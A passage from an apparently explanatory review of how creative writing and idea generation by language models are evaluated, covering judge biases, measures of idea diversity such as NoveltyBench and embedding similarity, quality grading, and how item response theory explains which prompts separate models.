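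Xia and colleagues trained a reward model called StoryReward on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Its better version scored 75.0% on StoryRMB, compared with 53.5% for the Qwen3-8B model it started from. In about 30,000 of the training pairs, the preferred story was a human original and the rejected one was a model's rewrite of it, for example with a changed ending. The researchers assumed the human version was better and checked this on only 20 samples. A model could do well on such pairs by learning to recognise human prose rather than to judge quality.

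They also ran a test in which that shortcut would not help, because Llama 3.1 70B wrote all the stories. It wrote 16 for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. StoryReward and five general-purpose reward models each chose one of the 16. People ranked StoryReward's choice above each other model's choice 68% to 75% of the time and below it 14% to 26% of the time, so StoryReward must have picked up on something other than authorship. The comparison didn't include GPT-4o or another large judge.

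Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains*, trained a judge called CrEval on a much wider range of creative tasks. Their dataset has more than 100,000 human-level answers and over a million synthetic ones. They report that CrEval matches human judgements better than existing methods, and that a judge needs both kinds of data to be robust.

### What judges over-reward

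Model judges tend to grade text by other models higher than readers do. The judge used by Tutone and colleagues graded the AI stories above the human ones on all eleven qualities. Readers found a clear difference on only two, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the AI stories. The judge and readers differed most on novelty, where the judge gave the AI stories 4.90 and the human stories 4.20, while readers gave them 3.18 and 3.03. Ismayilzada and colleagues found a similar gap with the three model judges in their study of five-sentence stories.

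Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so the bias must be towards machine prose in general. The size of the gap also depends on which quality is being graded. For overall creativity, the judge's gap (0.10) was about the same as the readers' (0.11). The judge's gap was statistically significant because its grades hardly varied. Translation may have made the human and AI stories seem more alike to the readers. The study offered all the stories in Italian, the native language of 91% of the volunteers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones, so anyone who read those in Italian was reading a model's prose.

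Xia and colleagues found the same lean in StoryRMB. In some of its sets, the right answer is a story by a person and the three wrong answers are by models. Existing judges were much less accurate on these sets than on those where models wrote all four stories.

Model judges also put a lot of weight on elaboration. In the ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected, readers' creativity scores correlated most strongly with their scores for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration and were unrelated to surprise. The judge also tended to give lower grades for originality and novelty to stories with higher perplexity under the judge model, meaning stories that were harder for the model to predict.

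Professional writers complain about ornate prose more than any other fault. In one of Surge AI's Hemingway-bench comparisons, a user asked for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One answer came from a model that then ranked second on the creative-writing leaderboard of EQ-Bench, a public benchmark that uses a judge based on Claude 3.7. Surge AI's expert counted four metaphors in its first five sentences and called the effect "excessive to the point of parody". The story also ended years after college, when the narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife. Several experts unanimously preferred the other answer, by Gemini 3 Flash.

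EQ-Bench's judge, which marks its preference on each criterion with plus signs, preferred the ornate story. It gave that story 28 plus signs across seven criteria, including coherence, following instructions and avoiding clichés. Gemini's story got three, for avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload". The judge therefore penalized the ornate story's excess, but that same excess earned it far more on the other criteria. Rajendhran and colleagues saw the same problem in training, when models they trained towards a rubric's positive dimensions began to write purple prose.

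The same preference can show up in ordinary requests. A mother who was angry with her partner asked for a text message to send him. Surge AI's expert found one answer insulting, too formal and partly inconsistent with the facts in her request. The judge preferred that answer and praised its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure", which suit an essay but not a text message.

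Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that model judges fail, and it chose these examples to make its case. It also claims more broadly that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". If that rate held across many pairs, the judge would be worse than chance and would lead developers to choose the wrong model more often than not, but Surge AI does not state how many pairs the figure covers, and "as little as" suggests it is the lowest of several figures. On 100 pairs, a judge guessing at random would score 43% or less about one time in ten.

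The marketing study is some evidence against the broader claim. Bhat and colleagues adapted one of their three judge prompts from EQ-Bench's. Under that prompt, all nine correlations with the practitioners' rankings were positive, from 0.14 to 0.63, and they included three of the study's five highest. But the marketing answers were at most 50 words long, which leaves little room for many metaphors, so EQ-Bench's criteria may work tolerably on short ideas and badly on stories.

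### Agreement among judges

Researchers sometimes defend a model judge by showing that other model judges give similar scores. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) made this kind of check in *One Model, Many Modes*. A small chat model wrote 950 answers to 95 open-ended prompts, and five models graded each answer from 1 to 5 for quality and novelty. Agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.586 for quality, 0.654 for novelty and 0.392 for the variety within each set of ten answers. All five gave the same quality grade to only 6.8% of the answers, mostly because some judges were stricter than others. But two judges preferred opposite answers to the same prompt in only 3% to 8% of quality comparisons, depending on the judges.

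This agreement is far higher than the 0.07 among the seven undergraduates who compared pairs of stories, although the texts and tasks were different. Agreement among the judges is not evidence that they match readers, and Chen and colleagues warn that it shows consistency, not correctness. Four of the five judges came from OpenAI, and models from one company probably have similar training and biases.

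Shared bias alone can make model judges agree with each other often. Suppose two judges each choose the story with more metaphors on 90% of pairs, and their exceptions are independent. They will agree with each other on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). If readers don't care about metaphors, each judge will agree with readers on only 50%. A jury of such judges would give steadier scores, but the scores would be no closer to readers' opinions.

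In the marketing study, Bhat and colleagues also gave the 16 models standard creativity exercises, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube. The three model judges ranked the models in broadly the same order, but they may not have agreed with people. On the three kinds of exercise that produced ideas, scenarios and stories, GPT-4o's originality grades correlated with the practitioners' ranking at 0.33 or less. No people graded the exercises, however, so the low correlations may only mean that a model can be good at the exercises without being good at advertising.

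### Why the figures differ

The results for untrained judges are hard to compare because the studies gave the judges different tasks and defined the right answer differently.

| Study | Texts | Source of the human verdict | Best untrained judge | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutone and colleagues | Reddit users' stories, graded singly | Ratings by 115 volunteers | τ = 0.23 for creativity (about 62% of pairs) | τ = 0 |
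| Fein and colleagues | Pairs of Reddit users' stories | Upvotes | 73% | 50% |
| Xia and colleagues | Sets of four stories, mostly by models | Models' rankings that people checked, or people's own | 66% | 25% |
| Li and colleagues | Stories by chatbots of 2023 | Creative-writing experts | 64% alone, 75% with a reference story | 50% |
| Bhat and colleagues | Short marketing ideas by 16 models | Choices by 678 practitioners | ρ = 0.63 | ρ = 0 |

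Part of the difference comes from the format. A judge that gives nearly every story a 5 can't show a small preference, whereas one that must pick the better of two stories always shows a preference. In the two studies of Reddit stories, judges that graded each story separately agreed with the human verdicts on about 62% of pairs, and judges that chose directly between two stories agreed on 73%. The studies also used different judges and different human verdicts, so they don't isolate the effect of format.

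The verdicts vary in quality. Each winner in LitBench had at least 14 upvotes and a clear lead. Each story in the study with volunteers had only about two ratings, which limits the agreement that any judge could reach. Expert panels are more consistent than ordinary readers, but the expert-rated Torrance test set covers only 48 stories. Models proposed most of the labels in StoryRMB, which makes them easy to produce in large numbers but weaker evidence of readers' preferences.

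Whether people or models wrote the texts probably matters more than either of these. The clearest evidence is that the LitBench reward model agreed with readers on 78% of human-written pairs but was close to chance on most collections of model-written text. The judge was the same in both cases, although the readers differed as well as the texts. A judge's agreement with readers on human stories is therefore weak evidence of how well it can compare chat models.

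The studies also differ in how much their texts vary in quality. Fein and colleagues removed pairs with similar upvotes, so their judges were never tested on close pairs. The Torrance stories include some by GPT-3.5, which passed far fewer of the experts' tests than the other two chatbots, so pairs that include its stories are easy to judge. The 16 marketing models were nearly tied. Developers usually want to compare two strong models or two versions of the same model, which tend to be close in quality, so a judge will probably agree with readers less often in those comparisons than its published accuracy suggests.

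## How can a list of ideas be scored for quality and variety?

Someone who asks a chat model for ten bakery names wants ten different names, so the list should be scored as a whole. Grading each name separately can't account for repetition, such as six names that are all puns on "dough". Ten copies of the best name would even get a higher average grade than a list with that name and nine weaker ones.

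Ideas can also repeat across lists that each look varied on their own. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for ten ideas each for fitness products. They had a model sort every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and product form, using 28 categories. Within a session, GPT-4o reached new categories as fast as a person did, at about 1.02 per idea. But the ideas largely overlapped between sessions. The people's 990 ideas included 208 different combinations of goal, need and form, while GPT-4o's included 89.

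Average grades don't show differences in variety. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave models different sets of papers before asking them for machine learning research ideas, and compared these with ideas written without papers. Four of the five ways of choosing papers increased the variety of the pooled ideas by 10% to 18%, but average grades for quality and novelty changed little.

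### Counting distinct ideas

To count the *distinct ideas* in a list, a program has to recognize ideas that are the same in substance and count them as one. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *NoveltyBench* on this notion, with 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and had GPT-4o pick the other 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations by looking for requests that should get varied answers.

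The test sends each prompt to a model ten times, in separate conversations, and sorts the answers into groups. Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same answer. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, it matched their labels 79% of the time.

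A program then goes through the ten answers in order. It compares each one with a random member of every existing group, adds it to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the number of distinct ideas.

A second score, which Zhang and colleagues call utility, also takes account of quality. A reward model grades each answer, and the researchers convert the result to a scale from 1 to 10. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, whatever its grade. Later answers count for less because the user may have stopped reading: the formula assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p = 0.8. For k answers,

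utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the grade of the i-th answer, and nᵢ is 1 if that answer starts a new group and 0 if it doesn't. With ten answers, the fraction at the front is about 0.224. It scales the sum so that ten different answers with perfect grades score 10.

Suppose a user wants a birthday present for a friend who cooks, and the ten answers fall into four groups.

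| Idea | Positions among the ten answers | Grade of its first answer | Weight of that position | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apron | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 8 | 1 | 8.00 |
| Chef's knife | 2, 6, 10 | 7 | 0.8 | 5.60 |
| Cooking class | 5, 8 | 9 | 0.410 | 3.69 |
| Spice set | 9 | 6 | 0.168 | 1.01 |

The contributions add up to about 18.3, and multiplying by 0.224 gives a utility of 4.1. If the four ideas had come first, in the same order, utility would have been 5.0 with the same four groups. Separate conversations have no meaningful order, so the difference is due to chance and averages out only over many prompts.

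Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Larger models often gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones from the same family. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave 5.2, for example, and the 405-billion-parameter version gave 3.2. The researchers also wrote eight answers to each of the 100 prompts themselves. These were more varied than most models' answers, even though the writers all worked or studied at the same institution.

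The classifier is 79% accurate, but its mistakes add up because the tenth answer may be compared with nine others. If it wrongly merged one in five pairs of different answers, independently each time, ten answers that were all different would be sorted into about 5.5 groups on average. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, averaged 6.7 groups, so the real rate of wrong merges is probably lower. Still, a low count is partly due to the classifier's wrong merges.

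Newer models do not clearly produce more varied ideas. Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026, and looked at the first idea from each of ten sessions. Those ten ideas covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for ten people. The minimum is three, which means every idea has the same goal, need and form, so the ten sessions nearly all began with the same kind of product. However, Wang and colleagues found that open-weight models from 2026 gave slightly more varied research ideas than their 2025 predecessors when neither had papers to work from.

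### Embeddings and the "Artificial Hivemind"

A cheaper method skips the grouping. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a model produces to represent the meaning of a text. The usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. Similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The average over all pairs in a set of answers shows how much the answers resemble each other.

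*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, argues that models repeat both themselves and each other. The study used embeddings to measure similarity among one model's answers to a prompt and among different models' answers. Its prompts, a collection called Infinity-Chat, are open-ended requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, such as one for a smartwatch feature for senior citizens. In the main example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

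In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, using a prompt nearly identical to the original study's. They had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 other models, they found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

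The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but the corrected one is hardly more flattering to the models. One metaphor dominates and the rest are rare. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise such a distribution with the *effective number* of ideas,

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of idea i. Four equally common ideas give 4, and one common idea with a few rare ones gives a number not much above 1. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. A plain count can't show this, because it treats an idea that turns up once in 600 answers the same as one that turns up 500 times. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example exaggerates how uniform the models are in general.

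Their other objection, which matters more to anyone who uses embeddings, concerns how the original study judged similarity. It treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared its results with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues picked out same-prompt pairs with different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Plenty of people would also compare time to a river, though, and neither study asked people the same questions, so nobody can say how much of the repetition is peculiar to models.

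The studies disagree about the remedy too. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably raised measured variety, and other researchers have had similar results:

- Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session the persona of a random ordinary person and told it to draft ten short titles, make them more distinct, and only then write out the ideas. In samples of 83 sessions and 83 people, the model's ideas covered 240 combinations of goal, need and form, and the people's covered 196.
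- Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string first and use it to choose an answer, which raised variety on NoveltyBench without lowering quality.

A variety score depends on the prompt as well as the model. A leaderboard has to use a fixed prompt, so its ranking may not hold for users who prompt differently.

### When are two ideas the same?

Deng and colleagues had a human baseline and scored the same ideas with two published embedding methods. The first links any two ideas whose similarity exceeds 0.80 and treats each connected cluster as one concept. By this measure, GPT-4o's ideas were 47.8% unique and the people's were 98.8%. The second scores each idea as 100 minus its similarity to the average of all the others. GPT-4o's ideas scored 6.9 and the people's scored 11.6.

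The first figure depends heavily on the size of the pool. When the pools had 100 ideas instead of 990, GPT-4o's figure rose to 86.4% and the people's to 99.3%, because an idea is less likely to have a near-duplicate in a smaller pool. The second method's scores hardly changed.

Embedding similarity also depends on wording. Two people in the study both suggested eating fruit every day, but they worded it differently, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. GPT-4o's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, mainly because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. People vary their phrasing more than a model does, so embeddings can make people look more inventive than they are.

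Sorting ideas into categories avoids this problem, and Deng and colleagues used it to check how much the embedding methods inflated the gap between people and GPT-4o. In pools of 100 ideas, the gap was 5.0 to 6.8 standard deviations on three category measures, 4.6 on the first embedding method and 16.4 on the second, so only the second inflated it. GPT-4o itself assigned the category labels, but a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned the same label 77% of the time and produced much the same ranking of conditions.

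The kettlebell and the jump rope are also a hard case for categories, because they would probably differ only in their fitness goal, strength for one and endurance for the other. A shopper benefits from seeing both, but for a company looking for a new product line, both are the same idea of adding sensors to gym equipment. No measure can determine whether the ideas are distinct without taking into account who is asking for them.

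*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to break each idea into core and supporting parts and describe each part by its purpose, mechanism and implementation. For example, washing clothes with pressurised carbon dioxide and washing them with near-critical water share a mechanism, cleaning with a pressurised fluid, but differ in implementation. A program then clusters similar purposes, mechanisms and implementations across the whole collection and measures how much the ideas overlap. Mechanism gets a weight of 0.4, implementation 0.3, purpose 0.2 and the links between these levels 0.1. For 100 ideas, the method needs 100 model calls, whereas a judge that compared every pair would need 4,950.

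In a test of StructSim, twelve people with engineering experience saw an idea and two variants for each question and chose the variant closer to the original. On the 233 questions where most of them chose the same variant, StructSim agreed with the majority 87.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the best embedding method and 50% for chance.

That gap probably overstates StructSim's advantage, because a model wrote the variants by changing exactly the parts that StructSim separates. On two of the six kinds of question, the plain embedding chose correctly only 3 times out of 72. A method that missed the difference would get about half of them right, so something in the way the model wrote the variants must have biased the embedding towards the wrong one. On the other four kinds, the plain embedding was right 78% of the time and StructSim 91%.

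A second experiment doesn't have this problem. StructSim and an embedding method each chose ten ideas from a pool of 60 to add as much variety as possible to an existing set of 40. The engineers, who had studied the 40 beforehand, rated StructSim's choices 3.37 out of 5 for novelty and the embedding method's choices 2.12. The ideas were all solutions to design problems, such as a measuring cup for blind people. Such solutions are easier to divide into purpose and mechanism than slogans or story premises are.

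The choice of method may matter less for rough comparisons. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had four open models answer 100 NoveltyBench prompts 15 times each, then measured the share of distinct answers and the average similarity between answers. Both measures ranked the models in the same order, from most varied (a DeepSeek model, with 38.3% distinct answers and an average similarity of 0.81) to least varied (Qwen3-14B, with 26.2% and 0.88). The two measures were less consistent on smaller differences. When the DeepSeek model reasoned in French instead of English, its share of distinct answers rose to 42.3%, which indicates more variety, but its average similarity also rose slightly, which indicates less.

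### Word-association tests

Psychologists have much shorter tests of creative thinking, which researchers now give to models. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The score is 100 times the average distance between the words' embeddings, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. In the Remote Associates Test, the test-taker instead sees three words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and has to find the one that connects them (cheese).

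Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave 55 models four semantic distance tests and compared the scores with seven benchmarks of creative work. They first checked how closely scores on each benchmark track general capability, which they measured with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
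|---|---|---|
| Arena creative writing | Users' votes | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench creative writing | A model judge's comparisons | 0.77 |
| Kombine | New combinations of unrelated concepts | 0.61 |
| Mazur creative writing | Stories with required elements, graded by model judges | 0.47 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Research ideas, graded by model judges | 0.18 |
| NoveltyBench | Utility of repeated answers | −0.32 |
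| Hivemind | Dissimilarity of repeated answers | −0.59 |

A correlation of 0.87 means that exam scores account for about three quarters (0.87²) of the variation in Arena's creative-writing ratings. On the two variety benchmarks, however, models that do better in the exam tend to repeat themselves more. Combining all seven benchmarks into one creativity score would mix measures that tend to move in opposite directions.

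To see what a word test adds, Schapiro and colleagues predicted each benchmark score from the exam score, then correlated the word test with the part of the benchmark score that the exam score did not predict. This is a demanding standard for Arena, because even a word test that matched Arena's ratings perfectly would correlate with the remainder at only √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49.

The Remote Associates Test correlated at 0.44 to 0.62 with the three writing benchmarks, but at only 0.08 to 0.28 after a correction for general ability, so it mostly measures that ability. The Divergent Association Task correlated at 0.49 to 0.76 before the correction and 0.39 to 0.68 after it, and was the only test with significant results on all three benchmarks both times. But two of the benchmarks use model judges, which tend to favor elaborate prose, so the test may partly predict that preference.

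None of the tests predicted variety. The Divergent Association Task explicitly asks for words that differ, but its correlations with the Hivemind scores (0.30) and NoveltyBench (0.06) were not significant. A model can do well on the task by giving nearly the same set of varied words every time. GPT-5.4 scored highest but used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40, even at a very high randomness setting.

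The same thing happened when developers trained base models, which only continue text, to follow instructions. Across five pairs of base and instruction-trained models, average scores on the task rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words a model used over 40 answers fell from 296 to 97. Schapiro and colleagues also wrote a simple program that builds a list by repeatedly picking distant words. It scored 94.1, well above the average person (78.4) and the average model (81.1), although it isn't creative in any ordinary sense.

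### Is the idea any good?

Grouping shows whether ideas differ, but not whether they are good. Research ideas are a hard test of quality scoring because few people can recognise a good one. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol graded each idea from 1 to 10 for validity, feasibility, significance and clarity, and the average was its quality score. GPT-5.6 Luna graded each idea's novelty from 1 to 5, once against the eight papers given to the generating model and once against papers found through a web search.

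Three PhD students graded 20 of the ideas using the same rubrics. The table compares the judge's grades with the students' average, and the students' grades with each other.

| Grade | Judge and the students' average | One student and another |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.307 | 0.501 |
| Novelty against the supplied papers | 0.680 | 0.420 |
| Novelty against papers found by search | 0.504 | 0.143 |

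The columns aren't directly comparable, because an average of three grades is more reliable than a single grade. If two students' quality grades correlate at 0.501, a perfect judge should correlate with the average of three at about 0.87, so the actual judge's 0.307 is poor. For novelty against searched papers, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.58. The judge came close to that limit, but only because the students agreed so little that the limit was low.

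Novelty against the supplied papers was the easiest to grade, probably because the judge only has to check for overlap with eight abstracts. Grading significance means predicting what a whole field will find useful.

With only twenty ideas, however, a measured correlation of 0.307 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.66. Wang and colleagues also tested the novelty judge on 277 ideas from RINoBench, a benchmark with reference novelty scores. With the same rubric, GPT-5.6 Luna's grades correlated with the reference scores at only 0.166, and the best model they tried reached 0.213. Luna chose the exact reference score, on a five-point scale, 32% of the time. The larger test is better evidence, so the 0.680 probably overstates how good the judge is.

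The choice of judge also affects the grades. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 each graded the same 900 ideas for quality. Their agreement was 0.196 on a scale where 1 means identical grades, and it rose to 0.549 after the researchers adjusted for some judges being stricter than others. Two systems' average quality grades can therefore be safely compared only if the same judge gave both.

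### Variety without quality

*CreativityPrism* (2025), a framework that combines existing creativity tests, scores quality separately from novelty and diversity because strings of random words would score very well on the last two without conveying any meaning. It also separates novelty, which is how far one answer departs from the usual ones, from diversity, which is how much a model's answers differ from each other. A model could suggest twenty different but ordinary presents for a cook, or the same very unusual one twenty times. *CreativityPrism* reports only weak, and sometimes negative, correlations between novelty and the other scores, so a novelty score can't replace the others.

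In NoveltyBench, Llama 3.2 1B ranked first of the 20 models for distinct ideas but fifteenth for utility, because many of its different answers were bad. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, can have a similar effect. When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, the number of combinations rose only from 89 to 97. At 2.0 the text was so often garbled that they couldn't sort it into categories. An embedding measure would still have scored that text, and probably given it a high score for variety.

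The utility score penalises bad answers only to the extent that its grader marks them down, and it can still rank a varied list of mediocre answers above a repetitive list of excellent ones. Ten different answers that each score 3 out of 10 have a utility of 3.0, while ten versions of one perfect answer have a utility of 2.2, because only the first one counts. This ranking suits someone who is brainstorming but not someone who wants a single good present. It depends on the patience setting, which is 0.8 here. At a patience of 0, only the first answer in the list affects the score. Zhang and colleagues found that the larger open models did better at that setting but lost ground to the smaller ones as patience increased.

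Another option is to count only the distinct ideas that pass a quality bar. Wang and colleagues mention that IDEAgent, a system for generating research ideas, does this. With a bar of 7, the list of presents for a cook would score 3, and the ten mediocre answers would score 0. The count is easy to understand and hard to inflate with nonsense. But whether an idea passes depends entirely on its quality grade, which is where the judge of research ideas agreed least with people. A judge can probably apply a low bar that only removes garbled or irrelevant ideas, and that may be enough for bakery names.

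## Why do prompts that are too simple or too tricky fail to separate models?

A judge cannot rank two models using a prompt they answer equally well, even if the judge agrees closely with readers. A *discriminating prompt* is one on which a stronger and a weaker model produce visibly different work. Many prompts are too simple to reveal a difference. Others are so tricky that every model fails, or that success depends on something other than writing.

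The usual measure of how well a set of prompts distinguishes models is *separability*, the share of model pairs whose score intervals on the benchmark do not overlap. Benchmarks lose separability through *saturation*, when the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer ranks them.

### Three requests

Suppose an evaluator sends three requests to a strong model and a weaker one. The simple one asks for a thank-you note to a neighbour who fed the cat. Both models thank the neighbour, mention the cat and offer to return the favour, in three or four correct sentences. The request gives no details about the neighbour or the friendship, so there is nothing else to get right. The judge has to choose between two notes that could have come from the same model, so its choice depends on something incidental, such as length or which note came first.

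The tricky request is for a farewell speech of eight sentences whose first letters spell FAREWELL, without using the letter E. This is impossible because two of the sentences have to begin with E. One model breaks the acrostic and the other uses an E, so the judge has to decide which failure is less bad. Dropping the acrostic makes the task possible, but it still doesn't test writing, because a flat, awkward speech with no E would beat a moving one that contains a single "the".

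A request for a speech at a sister's wedding falls between too simple and too tricky. The speaker and the sister didn't talk for three years, most of the guests know it, and the speaker wants people to laugh. A weaker model might leave out the three years, or apologise for them at length in front of the new in-laws. A stronger one might get a laugh with one line about them and then move on to the couple. The judge can tell these speeches apart, as any guest could.

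### What weak prompts cost

Let p be the share of comparisons that the better model truly wins, meaning that the reference readers would prefer its text. Let a be the probability that the judge picks the text those readers prefer. The better model gets the judge's vote if it wrote the better text and the judge is right, or if it wrote the worse text and the judge is wrong:

observed win rate = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5).

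If the judge's accuracy a is 0.75, the factor 2a − 1 is 0.5, so the judge's mistakes halve the better model's lead. A model that truly wins 60% of comparisons appears to win 55%, and one that truly wins 80% appears to win 65%. An accuracy of 0.75 is realistic for stories, since Fein and colleagues measured 73% for the best untrained judge and 78% for the best trained one.

The 95% interval around an observed win rate w extends about 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n) on each side after n comparisons. It excludes 50% once n reaches 1.96² × w(1 − w)/(w − 0.5)². The table gives this value of n for the judge above and for one that is right only 60% of the time.

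| True win rate | Observed, a = 0.75 | Comparisons needed | Observed, a = 0.6 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 51% | 9,600 | 50.4% | 60,000 |
| 60% | 55% | 380 | 52% | 2,400 |
| 80% | 65% | 39 | 56% | 260 |

The less accurate judge may be more realistic for two chat models of similar strength. The counts are also minimums, because they assume that the observed win rate equals its expected value, and about half the time it will be lower. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator needs about twice as many comparisons, roughly 780 instead of 380 and 85 instead of 39.

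Prompts that are too simple or too tricky push the probability that the better model wins a comparison towards 0.5. For example, both models succeed at a simple thank-you note, and both fail at a speech with impossible requirements. If the probability is exactly 0.5, no number of comparisons can separate the models.

Weak prompts also do harm when mixed with good ones in a benchmark, because they add noise to the average but no information about which model is better. If half the comparisons use prompts with p = 0.8 and half use prompts with p = 0.5, the judge's overall win rate for the better model is 57.5%. The evaluator then needs about 167 comparisons, including about 83 on the good prompts, whereas 39 comparisons on the good prompts alone would have been enough.

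All of this assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. More comparisons can't correct a systematic bias, such as a taste for ornate prose.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Exam designers dealt with the same problem long before chat models existed. Item response theory, a statistical theory of tests, gives each question, or item, a difficulty and a discrimination. In its two-parameter version,

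P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and k is its discrimination. (Textbooks usually write a for discrimination, but here a is the judge's accuracy.) When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The larger k is, the more steeply that chance rises with ability.

The table shows what four items would reveal about two models with abilities 1 and 2.

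| Item | Difficulty b | Discrimination k | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | −3 | 1.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.2 |
| Well matched | 1.5 | 1.5 | 32% | 68% | 36 |
| Too hard | 6 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Matched but erratic | 1.5 | 0.2 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5 |

An erratic item can have the right difficulty, but success on it is mostly luck. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out that a hard item on a reading test need not distinguish test-takers by proficiency. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) shows the same for AI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark. Engineering questions had the highest median difficulty, but how well questions separated models followed a different pattern across subjects.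 Picking the hardest questions would therefore not yield the ones that separate models best.

Adaptive tests use each item's difficulty and discrimination to choose which items to give. The information that an item gives about a test-taker is k² × P × (1 − P), where k is the item's discrimination and P is the chance of success. This is highest when P is 50%. An item that a model gets right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as one with the same discrimination that it gets right half the time. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 language models. They then tested other models by repeatedly choosing the item with the most information at the model's estimated ability. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, this gave more valid and less variable results than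 random selection did, with a fiftieth of the items.

When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run, the most informative questions were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. No fixed set of prompts can therefore suit every model, and a good set becomes less useful for separating models as they improve. They also found that many items with low discrimination had the wrong answer marked as correct. The impossible farewell speech is the same kind of mistake in a writing test, since a more capable model can't do any better on it.

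A four-parameter version of the theory describes both extremes. It adds a floor c, the chance that a model succeeds without full understanding, and a ceiling d, the highest chance that even an excellent model can reach:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−k(θ − b))).

The thank-you note has a floor near 1 and the impossible speech has a ceiling near 0. With a floor of 0.9, no two models can differ by more than ten percentage points. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted this version to the results of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the ability of DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model of late 2024, was well above 3.0. Stronger models have appeared since, so these benchmarks must be even less useful now for comparing the best ones.

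Those benchmarks have correct answers, but a leaderboard for writing could borrow the idea by giving each prompt a discrimination k in the rating formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−k(R_A − R_B)/400)).

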